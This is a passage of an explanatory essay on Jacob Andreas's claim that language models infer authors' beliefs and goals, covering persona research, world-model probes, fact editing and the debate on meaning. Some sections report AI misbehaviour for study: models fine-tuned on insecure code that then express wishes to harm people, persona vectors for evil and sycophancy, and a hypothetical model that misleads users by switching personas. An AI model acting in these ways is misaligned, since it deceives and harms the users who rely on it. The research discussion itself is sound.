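| Ordinary trivia questions (default) | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| Nothing | 28.9 | 23.4 |
| The start of a blog post | 35.7 | 24.0 |
| A friendly online chat | 47.5 | 23.3 |
| Professor Smith | 58.1 | 21.4 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5 | 10.9 |

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts. The professor's instructions were to give that reply unless completely certain. Almost all of the improvement over the default came from answers that were true but uninformative. The blog post and the chat did slightly better on answers that were both true and informative, although neither mentioned wanting to be truthful. So the model followed the description of a cautious author, but this mostly made it decline to answer.

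The conspiracy-theorist prompt is better evidence for Andreas. It contained no instructions, only three questions and answers on other subjects. GPT-3's answers stayed as informative as before, at about 98%, but fewer of them were true. One would expect this if the model had inferred what sort of person was answering. Lin and colleagues had already lowered the default prompt's score by dropping many questions that GPT-3 reliably got right with it, yet the conspiracy prompt's score was lower still. However, a model that had only learned that conspiracy theories tend to appear together would also behave this way, and it is hard to say how much more an inferred worldview would involve.

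### Representing an intention and having one

An obvious objection is that a model could infer an author's goals without sharing them, just as a novelist can work out what a poisoner would say without wanting anyone dead. *Implications of simulators* points out that people with beliefs and communicative intent wrote the training text, but a system that imitates them need not have either. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, arguing that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have them.

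Andreas accepts much of this. He denies that the toy network as a whole is an agent with communicative intent, and says neither of his claims makes models human-like in general. He holds that, in the right context, they have beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's mapping or planning software does. His definitions are undemanding. A belief is a part of an agent's internal state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is a part that carries no information about those observations but a lot about the agent's actions. By this standard, a thermostat's temperature reading is a belief and its setting is a desire.

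The objection is stronger against the second claim, that a model's representations relate to its text as a person's intentions relate to speech. Someone who says "Open the window!" stops asking once the window is open, but a model whose sentiment unit is held at its negative extreme would keep producing complaints whatever happened. The experiments support the last of the three steps, from intention to words. They provide much less evidence about the second step, in which a person chooses what to say because of what they believe and want.

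Bender and Koller's original charge, however, was about understanding, which they define as working out the intent behind an expression. A listener can understand a request to open a window without wanting it open. If a model could infer intents from text, it would be doing what they said it could not. Their best reply is probably that the model infers only a summary of how people with that intent tend to write. It might predict that the speaker will next complain about the heat without connecting any of this to an actual window.

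Researchers also have trouble establishing which beliefs and goals a system has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that different attributions may predict the same behavior equally well, and that there may be no fact about which is right. We can check what people say against what they do, but a model that only converses has no actions apart from its words. Models that write code or operate software provide more opportunities for this check.

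### A model of many authors

Andreas says that if a language model's training text came from people with incompatible beliefs, there is "no sense" in which we should expect the model as a whole to believe any proposition. Only the individual agents that it models in context have beliefs. In the encyclopedia example, the question of whether the network believes a disputed proposition therefore has no answer until someone gives it the start of an article.

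This seems right for disputed matters, but too strong for "any proposition". People who disagree about vaccines still agree that Paris is in France, and a model could represent that fact the same way for all of them. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) argues that in many contexts we should expect a system to track the truth because doing so helps it do something else, and that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Writers who disagree often describe the same events, so a model that had inferred what happened could better predict what each of them writes.

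Andreas also lists reasons why models infer or use these states badly:

- Learning hidden variables without labels is hard, and often settles on the wrong ones.
- A person's full set of beliefs and goals would not fit in the few thousand tokens that models could then take in.
- Planning can require an open-ended search, while a network performs a fixed amount of computation for each word.

The last two problems have eased because models now take in far longer texts and can write out their reasoning before they answer, but the first remains. Andreas suggested adding a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals, because a few dozen annotations had greatly helped programs that learn grammar.

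The way Andreas uses these failures also makes his claim hard to test. He treats coherent output as a sign that the model has inferred an author, and incoherent output as a sign that the inference failed. Since he claims only that models "sometimes" succeed, almost any behavior fits. An intervention that fails to change the output as predicted would count against the claim, and later researchers have run many more intervention experiments.

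### Personas

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), develop the idea most fully in *The Persona Selection Model*. They cite Andreas for the notion of "an agent model or persona" and don't claim that their starting point is original. In their account, a model first learns from text to simulate many characters. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an assistant, which mainly selects and refines one of those characters, the Assistant.

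Some of their evidence closely resembles the sentiment unit. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. When the researchers injected one of these patterns, the model displayed the trait. The "evil" pattern breaks down into components for insults, psychological manipulation and other behavior, and Marks and colleagues report that these components also respond to examples of such behavior in ordinary training text. So the model seems to use what it learned about people in text when it speaks as the Assistant.

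In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code when users asked for ordinary code, and the models then expressed wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if each training example is evidence about its author, as each proposition was in the encyclopedia, since someone who sneaks security holes into code is probably not a decent person. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code. In that case, the code was evidence of following instructions rather than of malice. This supports Andreas better than anything in his own paper, because the difference is hard to explain without referring to what the code implies about its writer.

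Later findings also limit the idea. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on which persona is active. This makes it less likely that a model has one general code for any speaker's intentions. Most of this work also concerns traits, which are easier to find than particular beliefs or plans. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, warn that prompting alone does not reveal which behaviors a model expresses, hides or resists, so the TruthfulQA results also call for caution.

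### Does one trained character give the model beliefs?

Andreas denies that a whole model has beliefs because its training text comes from many authors who disagree. Developers now train their models extensively to speak as a single character, so the natural default answer to "What does it believe?" is what that character believes. In the encyclopedia example, this would be like training the network further to write as one particular A-type author.

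Models can still write as the other authors, however. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in several models' activations that measures how far a model is acting as its usual Assistant. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end makes a model more likely to identify as something else, and some conversations cause a similar drift without anyone altering the activations. The direction exists in these models even before assistant training, when it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.

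But assistant training does seem to affect more than the Assistant's own lines. In one test, a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to continue the user's message. Heads leads to a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails leads to a task that involves poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. The pattern held across many variants, while the same model before assistant training usually gave each outcome about a 50% chance. The Assistant's preferences may have carried over to other characters, or the model as a whole may have acquired preferences. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it concerns preferences rather than beliefs, but a pure simulator of independent authors would not behave this way in either case.

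Marks and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which knowing every character's beliefs might not reveal that a model is misleading its user. The model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to speak as a lying Alice, or it might speak as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, but the user is still misled. If models work like this, Andreas is right that beliefs belong to the simulated agents, but researchers also need to know what determines which agent answers.

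## Why Andreas treats understanding as a matter of degree, and how his view developed

Andreas treats being a model of the world as a matter of degree, and he thinks it matters what kind of model people have in mind. Many others in this dispute talk as though a system either has such a model or doesn't. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that a network trained on text learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and the people in it. It also quotes Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning as saying that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence".

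### A map, an orrery and a simulation

In his August 2024 talk, Andreas compared three models of the solar system. One, a printed map, shows the planets' sizes and their distances from the sun. With a little arithmetic, you can use it to work out how much farther out Saturn is than Mercury, or how many Earths would fit inside Jupiter's red spot, although nobody wrote those answers down in advance. But you can't use it to predict where the planets will be in three weeks.

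You can use an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, to find the next eclipse, because turning its crank moves the planets forward in time. To find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, however, you would have to take the orrery apart, calculate the new orbits yourself and rebuild it. A full simulation calculates how all the bodies affect one another, so you would only need to change the starting conditions. But it needs far more computing power, and you have to specify your question in much more detail.

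On this view, a model is richer when it can answer more complicated questions and leaves less work to the user. When language models generate text in the ordinary way, Andreas placed them between the map and the orrery. They mostly look things up and sometimes do a very simple kind of simulation. He said they start to move higher when they can reason in writing before they answer, or use tools.

A language model that can write and run programs could simulate the solar system with Earth and Mars swapped, even if its own activations held nothing better than a map. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), including Andreas, propose a design of this sort in *From Word Models to World Models*. A neural model of language translates sentences into a formal "language of thought", and a separate probabilistic model does the reasoning. The researchers treat meaning as the translation from sentences into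 this formal language. When such a system answers a what-if question correctly, the answer comes from both models working together, so it is still unclear how much the language model understands by itself.

One problem with the comparison is that a map is only useful to someone who can read it. Bender could say the same about a language model, since she thinks the people reading its output supply the meaning. The best reply is probably that the network itself uses some of the information it represents, which researchers can show with interventions but not with probes alone.

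Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a precise definition of roughly what Andreas calls a map. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the text or other data that results from it, and f₁ the part of the network that turns this data into activations. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

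φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Here φ maps the world to a simplified description, and g extracts the same description from the activations. The sentiment unit in the review-writing network is an example. The world includes the reviewers and their feelings, φ is a person's judgment of whether a review is positive, and g uses the activation of one unit.

To rule out trivial cases, they add that the network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple function could read the description straight from the data. This matters because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map of where cities are, and researchers can extract it without a neural network. The definition also excludes a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up a stored answer for each possible sequence of moves. Andreas's scale starts from the questions a system can answer, so it needs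 a condition like this to distinguish a map from a very long list of answers.

### Moving Sundar Pichai to Apple

Andreas and his students tried editing facts inside a fairly small language model. Suppose that h is the model's representation of the name "Sundar Pichai", that the vectors f_Google and f_Apple stand for working at each company, and that the matrix W translates such vectors into the model's own activations. The edit subtracts one fact and adds the other:

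h′ = h − W f_Google + W f_Apple.

The model then wrote about Pichai as an Apple executive. Just telling it "Sundar Pichai works for Apple" had not worked, because it went on to call him the CEO of Google anyway. (The project began partly because the model wouldn't give one of the students a story in which Barack Obama was a firefighter, aged 27.)

The effects were local and rather messy. According to Andreas, the model would still name Pichai when asked who runs Google. The model also made him a vice president at Apple, not the CEO, and an attempt to move Vladimir Putin to Denmark failed. When the researchers edited "fork" so that forks were for chopping wood, the model became more likely to treat a fork as dangerous and as having a handle, which makes sense. Andreas recalled that the edit also raised the probability of something like having leaves, as one would expect if the model associates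 chopping with trees.

Andreas likened the Pichai edit to tearing out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else, which leaves the rest of the map unchanged. This is weaker evidence for where he places language models than it may seem, because the researchers changed only the representation of Pichai's name. As Andreas pointed out when someone in the audience asked, the edit can't affect a question that doesn't mention Pichai. Methods that change the model's stored numbers provide stronger evidence, since they could have effects everywhere but don't seem to make such global changes in practice either. Even this shows only that changing one stored fact doesn't update the others. A model might still work out the consequences if someone told it the fact in words, and by 2024 bigger models would write about Obama the firefighter.

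The second kind of evidence concerns how a model retrieves what it knows. A linear probe can tell from the name "Miles Davis" that he played the trumpet, but the model might use a different method when it predicts the word "trumpet". To find out, Andreas and his collaborators replaced the model's whole computation with a straight-line approximation,

o ≈ J s + b,

where s is the representation of the name, o is the output from which the model picks its next word, J records how much each part of o shifts when each part of s changes slightly, and b is a constant. They derived J from a few examples of a relation and tested it on new ones.

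This worked very well for the comparative forms of adjectives, the largest cities of countries and the gender that people stereotypically associate with an occupation. It failed for the CEOs of companies, the parents of famous people and the evolved forms of Pokémon, though models contain a lot of information about all three. Perhaps the model retrieves these facts in a more complicated way, or perhaps it doesn't treat "CEO of" as a single relation. Either way, the failures are stronger evidence about the limits of linear methods than about the quality of the model's map, because the map can include facts that take several steps to look up.

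The disagreements between probes and answers are more damaging. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on a study by Andreas's group, describes two ways to find out what a model believes. You can ask it a question, or train a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. The two should nearly always agree if the model has one coherent store of knowledge, but Andreas reported that they often don't. A model might represent internally that the singer Sting is not a police officer and still answer "yes" when asked whether he is. The probes were right somewhat more often than the answers, but each got some questions right that the other got wrong, and combining them sometimes raised accuracy a little.

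A probe learns from labeled examples, so it might combine evidence that the model itself never combines. That would explain some of the gap without the model having any hidden knowledge. But it would not make the model coherent, and Andreas wants even the simplest kind of model to be coherent. A map should not contain contradictions, and a model that believes a proposition should also believe whatever follows from it.

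As for simulation, he described a test that his colleagues at MIT were building. In one example, a piano is in front of Ellie, she turns left, and the model has to say whether the piano is now to her right or her left. The answer is her right, and finding it requires updating a spatial layout, not recalling facts about pianos. In 2024, these problems were hard for even the best models, while similar questions about social situations were fairly easy. So a model's place on the scale can differ from one subject to another, and "between a map and an orrery" describes at best its average position.

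### When the rules change

If a model has learned a procedure that works only under familiar conditions, it resembles an orrery, whose builder fixed the orbits. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), a group of nine that included Andreas, looked for such procedures in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by changing the rules of familiar tasks.

In ordinary arithmetic, for example, 45 + 36 = 81. In base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten, the answer is 82, because the ones column adds up to eleven, which is one nine plus two, so you write 2 and carry 1. The method is the same, with only one assumption changed. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, a chessboard with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped, guitars with altered tuning, and logic problems with premises that contradict common sense.

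The researchers gave 11 such tasks to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. To check that the models had understood the new rules, the researchers asked them much simpler questions, such as which number follows a given number in base 9.

They concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. This seems right, though it is hard to say how much the models relied on each. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, and we would not normally conclude that they had never understood addition. A drop in accuracy could mean that the model lacks the general method, or that it has the method but applies it unreliably when its usual procedure would give a different answer. Andreas's graded view is compatible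 with both explanations, so the result is less useful as a test of that view.

Wu and colleagues use "world model" to mean the conditions of a task, such as the number base, not anything inside the network, so the term has at least two meanings in Andreas's work.

The four models in that study are now several generations old, and newer ones may cope better with changed rules.

### How his framing changed from 2020 to 2026

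Andreas has not always sounded like a defender of models trained on text. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, says that meaning comes not from the statistical distribution of words "but from their use by people to communicate". It compares learning language from the internet to learning it from the radio, and says that models trained on text search for patterns of co-occurrence that are "void of meaning". Andreas was one of twelve authors, so he may not agree with every sentence.

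They sorted the experience available to a learner into five levels: a small collection of text, the whole internet, perception, physical action and social interaction. In one example, they consider whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with internet text may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that can also see may notice their shapes, but only one that has handled them will really appreciate that an orange feels like a baseball in the hand and peels like a banana.

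They also thought that larger text-only models were bringing diminishing returns. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, three models with 1.5 to 17 billion parameters scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, with 175 billion, gained only another 8 points. This view was too pessimistic about what more text and larger models would achieve. But they had already granted that text teaches "aspects of meaning", especially relations among words and inferences between sentences, and left open how much deeper this went.

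A year later, Andreas and his students were looking for implicit representations of meaning in BART and T5. This is the biggest shift in his recorded views, but it partly reflects a change of definition. The 2020 paper tied meaning to communication, while the beaker experiments used the narrower sense from dynamic semantics. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas returned to communication and claimed that language models are models of it "in a specific, narrow sense". Here he did depart from the 2020 position by arguing that a model could infer something about how people use language from the text they write.

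In 2023 Andreas seemed to say two different things within two weeks. In the abstract of his talk at New York University on 27 April, he wrote that language models encode "structured and manipulable models of situations". On 11 May, MIT News published an interview by Rachel Gordon, *3 Questions* (2023), in which he said it was "really unclear" whether anything inside a language model corresponds to a belief about the state of the world. One reason he gave was the argument from many authors. The other was that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, have no obvious place to store such a belief.

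The two statements are compatible. A model can represent that a beaker in the current text is empty without having a stable representation of anything outside that text, much as a reader can follow a novel without believing it. In the same interview, he said that language models could build coherent models of the world "a little bit", and that the problem was with the models of the day and was not a fundamental limit. ChatGPT had just given him a list of five papers by his research group. Four did not exist, and the fifth was by a colleague he had never written with.

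By August 2024, he was saying that models produce "rudimentary representations" of situations and world states, and only on some tasks and some occasions. This sounds more cautious than the April 2023 abstract, and the evidence had become more mixed in the meantime. Kim and Schuster had reanalyzed the beaker results, and his own group had found the uneven readouts and the disagreements between probes and answers. He seems to have changed his mind slightly about how tidy the representations are, though he had never claimed they were complete.

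Other differences between his statements come from changes in the models and didn't require him to revise any theory. In 2023, he noted that the models people were using typically couldn't see the table he was sitting at. In 2024, he said that newer models no longer made GPT-3's mistake about Jack's top.

Andreas has also become more explicit about which parts of the dispute are about words. The outline of his 2024 episode of The Gradient Podcast, *Jacob Andreas*, lists his "relationship with grounding fundamentalism" as a topic, along with a move from "meaning" to precise questions about language models. In the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk, he wrote that some of the questions are terminological, "but the most important questions are empirical". This is mostly right, since whether a model will lose track of the hat in Box 3 doesn't depend on how we define meaning. But experiments can't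 settle whether meaning must involve communicative intent, as Bender and Koller's definition requires.

Andreas has recently tried to fix the incoherence as well as measure it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Belief, Uncertainty, and Truth in Language Models* (2025) announced a talk on training models to be coherent and to express the right amount of confidence, so that they "not only model the world but also model themselves". In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues, including Andreas, trained models on tens of thousands of examples to describe what their internal features encode, how their activations affect one another and which words in a prompt influenced an answer. They used other interpretability methods to produce the correct descriptions.

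In Adam Zewe's MIT News profile *Learning the language of machine learning* (17 November 2026), Andreas suggests that researchers might train models to describe themselves accurately, instead of relying on "all these external tools" to examine them. In 2023 he doubted that anything in a model counted as a belief. The newer project doesn't depend on resolving that doubt, because a model could accurately report that its internal representations conflict.

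### Does meaning need reference?

Bender and Koller's argument leaves little room for degrees of understanding, because it treats meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, which a better-organized model of the language doesn't supply. Someone who holds this view could accept everything Andreas says about maps and orreries and still reply that he is describing increasingly good models of text.

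Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning depends on reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. They say the octopus test simply assumes this premise. There are familiar reasons to doubt it. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning, and "unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns. On their account, a concept gets its meaning from its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that don't rest directly on perception. Someone learns what a prime number is by learning how it relates to division and other numbers, and text is full of such relations.

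This suits Andreas's approach in two ways. First, Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell from a model's architecture, training data or training objective whether it has meanings, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Second, a conceptual role can be more or less complete. A model that moves Pichai to Apple but still has him running Google has only part of the role of "CEO", because the full role would normally rule out that combination unless something explained it. By this standard, the incoherence Andreas describes is a partial failure of meaning itself, not just a defect in how the model uses meanings it already has.

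The weakness of the conceptual-role view is that relations among concepts may not be enough to determine what the concepts are about. If someone swapped every mention of east and west in the training text, along with everything that depends on them, such as where the sun rises, the relations among the words would stay the same and a model would learn the same structure. The examples of Venus and unicorns don't solve this problem, because they show only that there is more to meaning than reference and that some words can have meaning without referring to anything. A language in which no word referred to anything would be much stranger.

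How serious this is depends on how much more a learner would need to connect the structure to the world. Wu and colleagues cite Patel and Pavlick's earlier finding that only a few demonstrations were needed to align language models' representations of spatial relations and compass directions with a grounded space. Bender and Koller would presumably say that the meaning came from the demonstrations. Andreas could say that a few demonstrations were enough only because the models had already learned most of the structure from text.
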